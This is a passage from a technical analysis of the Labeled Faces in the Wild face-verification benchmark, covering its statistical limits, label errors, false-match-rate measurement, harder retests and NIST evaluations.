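| DeepID2+ | 99.47% | 32 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Face++ | 99.50% | 30 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| DeepID3 | 99.53% | 28 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 22 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Tencent-BestImage | 99.65% | 21 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The standard errors given for Face++ and Tencent are three to four times too large, probably because both companies reported the standard deviation without dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$. Tencent classified one more pair correctly than FaceNet did.

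According to the 2007 report, a difference is not significant if the two standard errors overlap. This rule is too strict for systems tested on the same pairs. If one system makes 20 errors and another makes 14 of the same 20, their standard errors overlap, but the coin-toss test gives a p-value of 3%. Standard errors are also misleading near a perfect score. A system with no errors would have a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend the Wilson interval, which still has a sensible width when there are few errors or none. For 12 errors, it runs from about 7 to 21 errors.

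All these ranges apply only if a team runs the test once, as LFW's makers intended. If a team tried 20 versions of a system that each averaged 12 errors and failed independently, the best would typically make about six, and the team could publish 99.90% for a system whose true accuracy is 99.80%. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same pairs, so the real effect should be smaller.

### Wrong labels and the highest honest score

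Five of the 22 FaceNet answers marked as errors were correct, because LFW had mislabelled those pairs. Learned-Miller and colleagues concluded that even a perfect system should score no more than 5,995 out of 6,000, or about 99.9%. A system could score higher only by giving the wrong answer to at least one mislabelled pair. They think a system that does this while making hardly any other errors is "likely to be fitting to the test data in some manner".

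The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page now lists seven mislabelled pairs, after additions in 2017 and 2018, though its text still refers to six. With seven errors, a perfect system would score 5,993 out of 6,000, or 99.88%. Three of the errors are in subset 1, three in subset 5 and one in subset 7, so the system would score only 99.5% on two of the ten subsets. This variation between subsets would give its overall score a standard error of 0.07 points.

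All seven mislabelled pairs are listed as genuine. A wrong name can easily put two different people in a pair listed as genuine, but it rarely affects an impostor pair, which stays correct unless the misnamed photograph happens to show the other person in the pair. A perfect system would therefore appear to have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 7 in 3,000, or 0.23%, and a false match rate (FMR) of zero.

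Recognition systems have helped to find these mistakes. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (2011) describes how Face.com's system clearly separated two photographs labelled "Jim O'Brien", which turned out to show two basketball coaches with the same name. Other mislabelled pairs may still be unnoticed.

Label errors now account for a large share of the mistakes counted against the leading models. If the public ArcFace model judged all seven mislabelled pairs correctly, those pairs were scored as errors, and only about four of its 11 errors were real.

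The curators ask users not to correct the labels, because earlier systems did not have that advantage. Some researchers report a corrected score anyway. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) reports 99.68%, or about 19 mistakes, after removing the six or so pairs then known to be mislabelled. With the official labels, a system that made the same 19 mistakes and judged those six pairs correctly would score about 99.58%. A reader who compared a corrected score with an official one could mistake this 0.1-point difference for progress.

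### What 3,000 impostor pairs say about false matches

Only half of the test pairs can produce a false match. Suppose a system makes none in 3,000 impostor pairs. If its true FMR is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and this equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

By the rule of three, a system that makes no errors in $n$ trials could still have a true error rate as high as $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs is therefore compatible with a false match rate of one in 1,000.

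The paper on Face.com's system reports a true match rate of over 55% "for FAR=0", meaning at a false match rate (FMR) of zero. The system made no false matches on LFW's 3,000 mismatched pairs at that threshold, but this doesn't show that its true FMR is zero. A system with a true FMR of one in 10,000 would also make no false matches on those pairs about 74% of the time, yet it would accept 100 times as many impostors as a system with an FMR of one in a million.

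A test needs to produce some errors before researchers can estimate a rate rather than just put a limit on it. Dai and colleagues describe two common guidelines. The rule of thirty, from speaker recognition, requires at least 30 expected errors. The rule of ten, common in computer vision, requires ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±62%. With 3,000 impostor pairs, the lowest FMR a researcher can report is 1% under the rule of thirty and 0.33% under the rule of ten.

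| FMR | Expected false matches in LFW's test | Impostor pairs needed (rule of ten) | Impostor pairs needed (rule of thirty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.003 | 10 million | 30 million |

NIST reports border comparisons at a false match rate of one in a million. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) says that NIST's digital identity guidelines and the European border agency Frontex recommend a less strict rate, 0.1%, for biometric authentication. Even at 0.1%, LFW's test would produce only about three false matches, which is too few to measure the rate.

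Fallahi and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty as a percentage of the error rate. For a system that gets 0.20% of LFW's impostor pairs wrong, it is 67%, which they class as "poor". A test needs roughly 1,000 errors to measure an error rate to within about 6% of its value, so 3,000 pairs are enough for that precision only when the error rate is 33% or more.

### Half genuine, half impostor

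LFW's test has equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. Nearly all travellers at a border gate are the person in their passport photo, while almost all comparisons in a database search are between different people. Accuracy and the best threshold both depend on this mix.

The invented system in the opening section had almost the same LFW accuracy at three thresholds. Suppose it checks 100,000 travellers, 100 of them impostors, and also searches a list of 10,000 people for one person.

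| Threshold | LFW accuracy | Honest travellers stopped | Impostors let through | Wrong candidates per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99.77% | 67 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Original | 99.80% | 200 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Higher | 99.77% | 433 | 0.03 | 3 |

At the original threshold, the gate stops about 300 people, and two thirds of them are honest. On LFW, only one in 500 of the same system's non-matches is wrong. The share is higher at the gate because honest travellers outnumber impostors 999 to 1, not because the system is worse at recognising faces there.

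LFW's procedure sets the threshold that gets the most pairs right when half are genuine. At the gate, the lower threshold would get the most decisions right, because it stops the fewest honest travellers.

The system also has unusually good data for setting its threshold. It uses nine tenths of the test pairs, which come from the same photographers and face detector as the remaining tenth, used for testing, and have the same mix of people. An operator has to choose a threshold before the travellers arrive, often using photographs from other cameras. Dai and colleagues warn that their own thresholds would not carry over even to a different face detector or crop size.

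### Searching a list

At its original threshold, where the FMR is 0.2%, the system in the table returns about 20 false candidates each time it searches the list of 10,000 people. If a street camera sends it 5,000 faces a day, the system makes 50 million comparisons and returns about 100,000 false candidates a day. To reduce that to one a day, it would need an FMR of one in 50 million.

LFW's curators, Learned-Miller and colleagues, give a similar warning using the example of an office building whose security system stores the faces of a list of 901 people and has a verification accuracy of 99%. When someone on the list arrives, the system should match that person correctly but also match 1% of the other 900, which makes nine wrong people. It then has to pick the right person from ten similar faces. The curators call doing this half the time "already quite impressive", but the system would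 still identify only 50% of arrivals. With 9,901 people on the list, it would have to choose from 100.

The 50% is an assumption, and it looks pessimistic for later systems. A system ranks its candidates by similarity, and the right person often scores well above the rest. FaceNet, for example, ranked the right person first among a million faces 75% of the time. But if the person isn't on the list, all 20 candidates in the earlier example are wrong, and only a stricter threshold can remove them.

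In 2015 Kemelmacher-Shlizerman wrote that LFW results typically implied a false match rate of 1% to 5% for the top algorithms, while only a rate of one in 100,000 or one in a million would be meaningful for a collection of a million faces. The leading systems have since reduced the implied rate to a few tenths of a percent, which is still thousands of times too high for searching such a collection.

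### Using every pair in the collection

The 6,000 pairs are a tiny fraction of the roughly 87.5 million that can be formed from LFW's photographs, nearly all of which are impostor pairs. Researchers who object that LFW's test is too small can use all the possible pairs.

In *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, Liao argued in 2014 that an LFW accuracy of 97% could hide an FMR of 3%, and that 3,000 impostor pairs were too few to measure low rates. Liao and three colleagues developed an alternative, BLUFR, with ten trials that each compare an average of 156,915 genuine and 46,960,863 impostor pairs. Researchers report the true match rate at an FMR of 0.1% and rank systems by the mean of the ten trials minus one standard deviation, which penalises systems whose results vary between trials. BLUFR also includes an open-set search of a gallery of 1,000 people.

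The stricter threshold made a large difference to the systems of the time. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) describes one that scored 98.23% on the standard test. Under BLUFR, which uses photographs from the same collection, it accepted only 87.65% of genuine pairs, wrongly rejecting about one in eight.

Current face-specific models do much better. In the crop tests by Sony and colleagues, which used every pair, ArcFace and AdaFace accepted about 99% of genuine pairs from tight crops at an FMR of one in 10,000. Fallahi and colleagues list a 2024 result of 0.04% for both error rates on all the pairs. They calculate that this many impostor pairs is enough to measure an FMR as low as about one in 90,000 to within 6% of its value. Under the rule of ten, the same number would be enough to measure an FMR as low as about one in nine million.

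So researchers can largely solve the problem of the standard test's size without new photographs. But these calculations are too optimistic because they treat each pair as a separate piece of evidence.

### Why 87 million pairs are not 87 million tests

LFW's 5,749 people form

$$\frac{5{,}749 \times 5{,}748}{2} \approx 16.5 \text{ million}$$

pairs of people. The 87 million impostor pairs come from comparing different photographs of these same people, about five times per pair of people on average. Even the 16.5 million are not independent, since each person belongs to 5,748 of them. George W. Bush's 530 pictures appear in 6.7 million impostor pairs, nearly 8% of the total. If a system confuses him with a senator who has ten pictures, that one resemblance could cause up to 5,300 false matches.

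This problem is much smaller in the standard test. Its 3,000 impostor pairs have 6,000 slots to fill from 5,749 people, so most people appear only once or twice. The genuine pairs are less independent, because all 3,000 come from at most 1,680 people. For example, the Jim O'Brien mistake spoiled two genuine pairs, because the photograph of one coach was paired with two photographs of the other. The range of 6 to 21 errors should therefore be slightly wider.

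Dai and colleagues measured how much independent evidence another collection, IJB-C, contains. They redrew its people at random 1,000 times to see how much the measured FMR varied, then calculated how many independent pairs would have given the same variation:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{variance of the measured FMR}},$$

where $p$ is the true FMR. IJB-C's official test has 15.6 million impostor comparisons between 3,531 people, who form 6.2 million pairs. At an FMR of one in a million, these were worth only 2.7 million independent comparisons, with a 95% range of 1.8 to 3.9 million. The system made 15 false matches at that setting, which would seem to satisfy the rule of ten, but they were worth fewer than three independent ones.

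The rule of ten requires 4,473 people for an FMR of one in a million by Dai and colleagues' count of pairs of people, and the rule of thirty requires 7,747. LFW has enough people for the first rule but not the second. If each of its pairs of people yielded as many independent comparisons as a pair in IJB-C, LFW would have about seven million at this FMR, too few for either rule. It would have enough for both at an FMR of one in 100,000. These estimates based on IJB-C are rough because the two collections have very different numbers of pictures per person.

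Ignoring the dependence can lead to wrong conclusions. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two algorithms with the same true FMR of 10% and tested them on 50 people with five images each, which gives 30,625 impostor pairs. In one example, three of the six methods they tried for calculating uncertainty gave ranges so narrow that one algorithm appeared worse than the other. One of the three was the ordinary Wilson interval, which treats the pairs as independent. For all-pairs tests, they recommend a version that adjusts for shared people.

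The same problem affects operators who set thresholds. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) tested eight networks on six benchmarks and found that a threshold set from all the impostor pairs in a group of people could produce 2.87 times the intended false match rate. A safety margin that treated the pairs as independent should have worked in 95% of draws, but in the worst case it failed in 55% of them.

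Fallahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the fact that some pairs share people, and they call its results a lower bound on the uncertainty. They checked the method against real scores by repeatedly sampling random pairs from LFW and two other collections, and the variation agreed closely with their predictions. But every sample came from the same people, so the check measured how much results vary with the choice of pairs but not with the choice of people.

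Using every pair also introduces label errors that are not in the official 6,000 pairs. The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page lists three people who appear under two names each, such as "Wang Nan" and "Nan Wang", and more than a dozen pictures filed under the wrong person. The official test never treats the two names as an impostor pair, but an all-pairs test does, so it counts a correct match as a false one. An FMR of one in a million allows only about 87 false matches in 87 million pairs. Mislabelled pairs would use up some of these and force the threshold higher, making the system look worse than it is.

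### More pairs of the same photographs

An all-pairs test helps with groups that are rare in LFW. The official test probably contains only about 21 impostor pairs in which both people are Black. If Han and Jain's percentages hold for people as well as images, LFW has nearly 490 Black people, who form about 118,000 pairs. By the rule of ten, that could be enough to measure an FMR of one in 10,000 for this group, though this ignores dependence between pairs. However, the curators warn on LFW's home page that they did not design the set for strong conclusions about subgroups.

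Testing a system on more pairs like those in LFW would not show how it performs on kinds of photographs that LFW lacks. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 0.2% of genuine pairs like those in LFW but 3% of travellers whose passport photographs are eight years old. Testing it on a million more LFW-like pairs would estimate the 0.2% rate very precisely, but a border gate operator who relied on that estimate would expect 2 wrongful rejections per 1,000 of these travellers instead of 30.

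Dai and colleagues found a larger effect in a test with far more people. They tested an ArcFace network on 150,000 people from WebFace42M, excluding anyone who appeared to be in the network's training data. These people form 11 billion pairs, enough to measure an FMR of one in 100 million. At an FMR of one in a million, the network wrongly rejected 18.52% of genuine pairs when the test used four randomly chosen photographs of each person, and 0.85% when it used the first four in each person's folder.

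Choosing different photographs of the same people changed the error rate 22-fold, even though the network was the same and the threshold barely changed (0.465 and 0.456). The first few photographs that a web search had collected of each person were more alike than the random ones, with an average similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.60.

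## Retests of the same models on harder pairs and poorer images

Several groups have tested the same models on LFW and on pairs with one added difficulty. In *Goldilocks*, Wu and colleagues ran 15 current face-specific models on LFW and seven other tests that follow its procedure. The models combine five training methods with three training sets.

| Test | Main difficulty | Average accuracy | Wrong pairs per 6,000 |
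|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | | 99.79% | 13 |
| CFP-FP | One face in profile | 98.91% | 65 |
| AgeDB-30 | About 30 years between photographs | 98.05% | 117 |
| CALFW (Cross-Age LFW) | Age differences | 96.09% | 235 |
| CPLFW (Cross-Pose LFW) | Pose differences | 94.04% | 358 |
| Hadrian | Beards | 92.62% | 443 |
| Eclipse | Very dark or very bright faces | 82.81% | 1,031 |
| ND-Twins | Identical twins | 71.56% | 1,706 |

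Newer models score about the same on the established tests. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.85% on LFW, 96.15% on CALFW and 94.63% on CPLFW for its best network.

### Lookalikes and twins

Fine-grained LFW (SLLFW) replaces LFW's random impostor pairs with pairs of lookalikes. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018) reports that crowd workers picked 3,000 such pairs from LFW's own photographs, mostly of people of the same sex and race and of similar age.

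Wu and colleagues say that existing models get over 97% right on this test, which means fewer than 180 errors, compared with about 13 on LFW. LFW's easy impostors therefore raise a current model's score by less than three percentage points. But the workers chose pairs of faces that look alike to people, and a network may confuse other pairs.

Identical twins are much harder to tell apart. For ND-Twins, Wu and colleagues used photographs from a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. They first selected the 6,000 pairs that were hardest for a face recognition model, and no model they tested did better than guessing. They then loosened the selection but still favoured difficult pairs, so the 71.56% score depends partly on how hard they chose to make the test.

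*Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* avoids this problem by using nearly all possible pairs from 12 photographs of each twin in 80 sets of celebrity twins. Twelve models averaged 97.0% to 97.7% across LFW and four other standard tests, but scored between 73.1% and 76.5% on the twins. ArcFace scored under 60% on seven sets of twins and at least 90% on 17.

More than half of these sets include a twin with a distinguishing mole or other mark. When the researchers erased the mark from one twin's photographs and ran ArcFace again, its similarity scores hardly changed. They suggest that networks learn to ignore such marks during training, because the training data contains few twins and because developers often flip the pictures left to right, which moves a mole to the other cheek.

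Even 75% is higher than a system would score on twins in real use, because the test sets its threshold using other twins. In a 2022 NIST test with an ordinary threshold, most algorithms accepted one twin as the other at least 98% of the time. Only three or four births in 1,000 produce identical twins, so this weakness affects few travellers at a border gate.

### Age and pose

Age helps to separate LFW's genuine pairs from its impostor pairs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two faces differ in age by an average of 4.94 years in genuine pairs and 14.85 years in impostor pairs. The whole collection spans only about two years, so the first figure can't be the true time between photographs and probably comes from estimates of how old each face looks. A program that estimates age with similar errors could still use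 the difference between the averages to help tell the two kinds of pair apart.

*Cross-Age LFW* (2017) removes this clue. It collects photographs of LFW's people at clearly different ages and pairs impostors of the same sex and race. The average age gaps became 16.61 years for genuine pairs and 16.14 for impostor pairs. The 15 models made about 18 times as many errors on this test as on LFW.

Ageing can't explain all of that increase, because the same models made only half as many errors on AgeDB-30, which has age gaps of about 30 years. Matching the impostors by sex and race probably accounts for some of CALFW's difficulty. Wrong labels may account for more, since all 15 models scored between 95.97% and 96.18% regardless of their training data, as they would if they were all marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs.

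CFP-FP pairs a frontal photograph with a profile, a view almost absent from LFW, and the models averaged 98.91% on it. On frontal pairs from the same collection, the network in *FaceMoE* (2026) scored 99.86%. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that changing one photograph from frontal to profile lowers a current system's accuracy by about one point. The drop on CPLFW is nearly six points, although many of its faces are not in full profile. Its impostor pairs also match in sex and race, so its lower score reflects more than pose.

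### Beards and bad exposure

Wu and colleagues built Hadrian and Eclipse from police mugshots. Each genuine pair in Hadrian shows the same man clean-shaven and with a full beard, in photographs taken no more than five years apart. Each impostor pair shows two bearded men. In Eclipse, a genuine pair has one underexposed and one overexposed photograph, while the photographs in an impostor pair are either both underexposed or both overexposed.

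Randomly chosen pairs from the same mugshots gave scores of about 99.8%, so the type of photograph doesn't explain the low scores. Both tests instead use genuine pairs in which the same person looks different and impostor pairs in which two people look alike. For Eclipse, the researchers also kept only the 1,000 hardest genuine and 1,000 hardest impostor candidates in each demographic group before a final check. The 82.81% score therefore doesn't estimate how often a system fails in bad light.

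Scores also differed by race and sex, which an overall score does not show. The five models trained on MS1MV2 averaged 97.1% on Hadrian's Black men and 86.9% on its white men. On Eclipse they averaged 95.6% for Black men, 93.1% for white men, 73.7% for Black women and 66.4% for white women.

The way pairs were selected may explain part of the low figure for white women. The researchers chose the hardest 1,000 genuine pairs for each group, from 7,000 candidates for white women but only 1,808 for Black men, and the hardest 1,000 from a larger pool will usually be harder. Pool size can't explain the whole pattern, because there were more candidates for white men than for Black women, and the results were still much better for white men.

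### What a small face loses

The number of pixels between the pupils is a common measure of the detail in a picture of a face. The pupils are about 35 pixels apart in the 112-pixel crop that most current networks use, and roughly as far apart in LFW's pictures. In a face photographed from the far end of a street, they may be fewer than ten pixels apart.

A pattern of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels for each repeat, so a crop $w$ pixels wide can show at most $w/2$ repeats across the face. A 112-pixel crop can show up to 56, enough for the edges of the eyelids and the outline of the lips. A 14-pixel crop can show at most seven, and each eye covers only two or three pixels, enough to show a dark patch but not its shape.

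In *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies*, Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021) shrank test photographs, enlarged them again and compared them with the originals to measure where detail was lost. The largest changes were around the eyes, nose and mouth, which are especially useful for telling people apart. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) points out that enlarging a small picture adds pixels but can't fully restore the lost detail.

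Human reviewers can't make up for this loss either. *Peepers & Pixels* found that people were right 50.7% of the time with ten pixels between the pupils and 35.9% with five, at or below chance. Their average confidence was still above 70%.

### Shrinking LFW's photographs step by step

In a 2021 study, Knoche and colleagues shrank LFW's faces from 112 pixels to 5. Accuracy fell from 99.23% to about 55% when both pictures in a pair were 5 pixels, and fell even further when only one was.

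To see why, the researchers tracked the similarity scores. At full size, genuine pairs had an average similarity of about 0.7 and impostor pairs about 0. These averages barely changed until the faces were smaller than about 60 pixels. Between 60 and 20 pixels, the average for genuine pairs fell, while the average for impostor pairs stayed about the same.

When the researchers shrank one picture in a pair below about 20 pixels, the similarity between two pictures of the same person fell towards 0, as if they showed strangers. When they shrank both, the similarity of all pairs rose towards 0.9, because the network gave nearly the same description to every tiny face.

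A system with a fixed similarity threshold of 0.4, which separated the full-size pairs well, would reject most genuine pairs when comparing a tiny camera image with a sharp passport photograph. It would also accept most strangers when comparing two tiny camera images. LFW accuracy only partly reflects this problem because the procedure chooses a new threshold for each test. To do the same, an operator would need to know in advance how small the faces will be.

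In *Octuplet Loss*, Knoche, Elkadeem and colleagues (2022) tested whether more training could help a network match pairs in which one picture had been shrunk. They continued training an ArcFace network on groups of full-size and shrunken faces, rewarding it for grouping pictures of the same person across both sizes. The table averages seven tests: LFW, SLLFW, CALFW, CPLFW, AgeDB and two from the CFP collection.

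| Width of the smaller face (pixels) | Between the pupils (approx.) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 35 | 95.01% | 94.65% |
| 56 | 18 | 94.67% | 94.46% |
| 28 | 9 | 91.49% | 93.65% |
| 14 | 4 | 69.83% | 90.72% |
| 7 | 2 | 50.82% | 83.07% |

Much of the collapse at 14 pixels was therefore due to the network's training rather than to missing information. On LFW alone, the retrained network got 98.28% right with one face only 16 pixels wide, and 90.38% at 8 pixels. Most LFW pairs can evidently be judged correctly without fine detail in one of the faces, so a high score is weak evidence that a system uses such detail well.

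### Why real poor images are worse

Shrinking a good photograph on a computer produces a less noisy image than a distant camera would record. If a program replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average, the coarse pattern stays accurate and random noise falls to about an eighth of its original level. A distant camera records one pixel in place of those 64, so it has no such averaging to reduce its noise. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018), a survey, reports that shrunken photographs are a poor substitute for faces that a camera captured at a small size.

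Blur removes much the same detail as shrinking. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026) treats a moderate blur as roughly equal to an 18-pixel image, and finds that how badly an image is damaged matters far more than the type of damage. But a distant, moving person is likely to be both small and blurred, and the same blur covers a larger share of a small face.

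Shrinking an image only deletes information, whereas heavy compression also adds false patterns that distort the face, as *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) explains. The common JPEG format compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. One bad block affects only a small area of a 112-pixel face, which is 14 blocks wide, but it can spoil a quarter of a 16-pixel face, which is two blocks wide.

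*FaceMoE* tested blur and compression separately on LFW, altering one picture in each pair.

| Change to one picture | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs in 6,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 15 |
| Slight blur | 99.71% | 17 |
| JPEG compression at 30% | 99.6% | 24 |
| Heavy blur | 76.53% | 1,408 |

Compression did little harm to these large faces, and the test did not combine it with blur or a smaller size.

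Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021) came closer to real conditions in *Cross-Quality LFW*. They blurred many of LFW's photographs with randomly shaped filters, shrank them to between a third and a sixteenth of their width, and mostly paired a poor picture with a good one. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 99.50% on LFW to 74.22% on the new test, called XQLFW. MagFace, a similar network, fell from 99.63% to 76.95%.

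They also made a version from unaltered LFW photographs, using the pairs that differed most in quality. ArcFace still scored 99.13%. Even LFW's worst photographs are evidently good enough for a modern network, so no choice of pairs from the original collection could have revealed the weakness.

### Surveillance images

Several test sets contain faces that were small or distant when the camera recorded them. TinyFace has web pictures with faces averaging 20 by 16 pixels, according to Kim and colleagues. SurvFace comes from surveillance cameras, and DroneSURF from drones filming 58 people. The drone follows its subjects in DroneSURF's "active" videos and films an area in the "passive" ones. Babnik and colleagues tested the same networks on all three sets and on LFW.

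| Test | Measure | AdaFace, trained on MS1MV2 | AdaFace, trained on WebFace4M | FunFace, trained on WebFace4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Accuracy on pairs | 99.82% | 99.80% | 99.85% |
| TinyFace | Right person ranked first | 68.21% | 72.02% | 73.31% |
| DroneSURF, active | Right person ranked first | 59.00% | 72.91% | 75.06% |
| DroneSURF, passive | Right person ranked first | 27.51% | 41.62% | 44.10% |
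| SurvFace | True match rate at an FMR of 1% | 7.55% | 10.37% | 16.18% |

Small faces alone don't explain the difference between 99.85% and 73.31%, because the first score is for comparing pairs and the second is for searching a gallery. Guessing gets half of LFW's pairs right, but it almost never ranks the right person first in a large gallery. Searching is also harder than comparing pairs even with good photographs, as FaceNet's results among a million faces showed.

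Comparisons within one measure are safer. FunFace did much worse on the passive drone videos than on the active ones, though both had the same number of people. On SurvFace, the best network rejected about 84% of genuine pairs even at an FMR of 1%, which is far too loose for a border gate. Babnik and colleagues did not train their networks on SurvFace's own images, and doing so might have improved the results. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) reports 75.99% for AdaFace on TinyFace after additional training for low-quality images.

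IJB-S tests whether a system can match people in surveillance video to good still photographs. In the best result in the 2025 review by Kim and colleagues, the system ranked the right person first about 73% of the time.

Some failures can be avoided if the camera takes more than one picture of each person. Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance*, filmed about 600 volunteers walking past a Dubai Police security camera and compared the frames with good reference pictures. ArcFace wrongly rejected 13.19% of genuine pairs. When a second program first discarded frames in which the person was too far away or facing the wrong way, the rate fell to 0.04%. The paper gives no false match rate. It also doesn't report how many people had no usable frame left, which matters for street cameras because passers-by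 can't be asked to look again, as travellers at a gate can.

### Whether better LFW scores go with better scores elsewhere

LFW could still help people choose between systems if the systems that do better on it also do better on harder tests. The best evidence that they do comes from Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who ran 24 models on LFW and six other sets of real photographs. The correlation between the models' accuracies on any two of the sets compared was rarely below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

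They also compared the order in which each set ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. When they ranked models by FNMR at an FMR of one in 1,000, LFW's average correlation with the other sets was 0.89. That is high, but the other six averaged between 0.95 and 0.97.

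These 24 models differ greatly in quality. They include small networks for phones, versions of the 2015 FaceNet design and seven networks trained only on computer-generated faces. Even an easy test can separate a weak model from a strong one. None of the seven sets consists of surveillance images, so the result is not evidence about TinyFace or SurvFace.

Among leading models, LFW scores no longer track scores on the harder tests. The 15 models of Wu and colleagues all scored between 99.73% and 99.82% on LFW, a range of about five pairs. The rank correlations between LFW and the harder tests, calculated from their published scores, are −0.24 for CPLFW, −0.04 for Eclipse and 0.15 for Hadrian. With 15 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. CPLFW and Eclipse have a correlation of 0.70 with each other, so the harder tests still detect differences that LFW misses.

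Training data account for many of those differences. Models trained on Glint360K made 23% fewer errors on CPLFW and 37% fewer on Hadrian than models trained on MS1MV2, but about one more error on LFW. Similarly, in the surveillance table, changing AdaFace's training set raised its active DroneSURF result by 14 points, while it misclassified one more LFW pair.

LFW scores probably stopped tracking results on harder tests around 2018. Kim and colleagues say that training methods introduced at about that time, including ArcFace, pushed LFW scores to their ceiling and led researchers to turn to poorer images. Babnik and colleagues compare models trained on MS1MV2. On LFW, ArcFace scores 99.83%, CurricularFace (2020) 99.80%, AdaFace (2022) 99.82% and FunFace (2026) 99.82%. On TinyFace, the last three score 63.68%, 68.21% and 69.07% respectively.

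Larger differences on LFW can also mislead if the systems are designed for different kinds of image. ST-M1, which Knoche and colleagues trained to handle small faces, made about 162 errors on LFW, compared with 30 for ArcFace. On XQLFW, ST-M1 made 542 errors and ArcFace made 1,547.

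## Independent evaluations and systems in use

In *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) of Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, tested one system on LFW and on photographs of Chinese people they had collected to imitate the identity checks customers wanted it for. The system scored 99.50% on LFW, then a record, with 30 of 6,000 pairs wrong. For the identity check, they set the threshold to allow one false match in 100,000 impostor pairs. At that threshold the system accepted only 66% of genuine pairs, so a bank using it would have turned away about one honest customer in three.

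Zhou and colleagues blame the training photographs for much of this. The system had learned from web photographs of celebrities, whom they describe as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful", and who showed little change in age. In the identity check, many of the failed pairs were photographs taken years apart. Identity overlap can't explain the high LFW score, because the team had removed LFW's people from the training data by hand.

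The strict threshold probably also caused much of the drop. Even on LFW photographs, one system of the period rejected about one in eight genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, and Megvii's setting was 100 times stricter. The paper gives no result for the identity photographs at a looser threshold, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from the threshold, the age gaps or the change to Chinese faces.

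The Megvii team also showed people the pairs that the system had got wrong. The averaged answers of ten people were right for 90% of these pairs, and the team concluded that machines were still far behind humans at this task. The comparison is biased against the system because it leaves out the pairs the system got right. The passport officers tested in Sydney accepted one false photograph in seven, so people would probably not achieve an FMR of one in 100,000 either.

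Software has improved greatly since then. NIST found that the share of searches that failed to return the right face fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, by which time the best programs had all switched to neural networks. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, the scientist who leads much of this testing, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of photographs of different people would reach.

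### How NIST tests software

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, whereas LFW's are public. Developers from any country can submit a finished program for free, and NIST runs it on its own computers without inspecting how it works. NIST has also set time limits, such as 1.5 seconds on one processor core to turn a picture into a template, which would exclude a large vision-language model.

For each kind of photograph, NIST fixes the FMR and reports the resulting FNMR. The photographs come from real government work:

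- Mugshots are posed, well-lit police photographs of more than a million adults in the United States.
- Visa photographs are mostly good portraits of applicants from more than 100 countries. Some are scans of paper prints.
- Border photographs come from webcams that officers point at travellers. Time is short, and strong light behind the traveller sometimes leaves the face dark.
- Kiosk photographs come from machines that travellers use without an attendant. Many show the face at a steep downward angle, cut off part of it, or include somebody else in the background.

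NIST's impostor pairs are harder than LFW's in one respect, because NIST compares men only with men and women only with women, whereas LFW has many mixed pairs. The border collection includes more than a million people, which is enough to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

### The results in 2026

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the NIST results as of 19 October 2026, when the list had one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells face recognition software and has an algorithm on the list, so it has a commercial interest in how the results look, but its summary shows a competitor ahead of it in every category. The table gives the FNMR for Neurotechnology's algorithm, the best algorithm in each category and the median one.

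| Photographs compared | FMR | Neurotechnology | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in a million | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in a million | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
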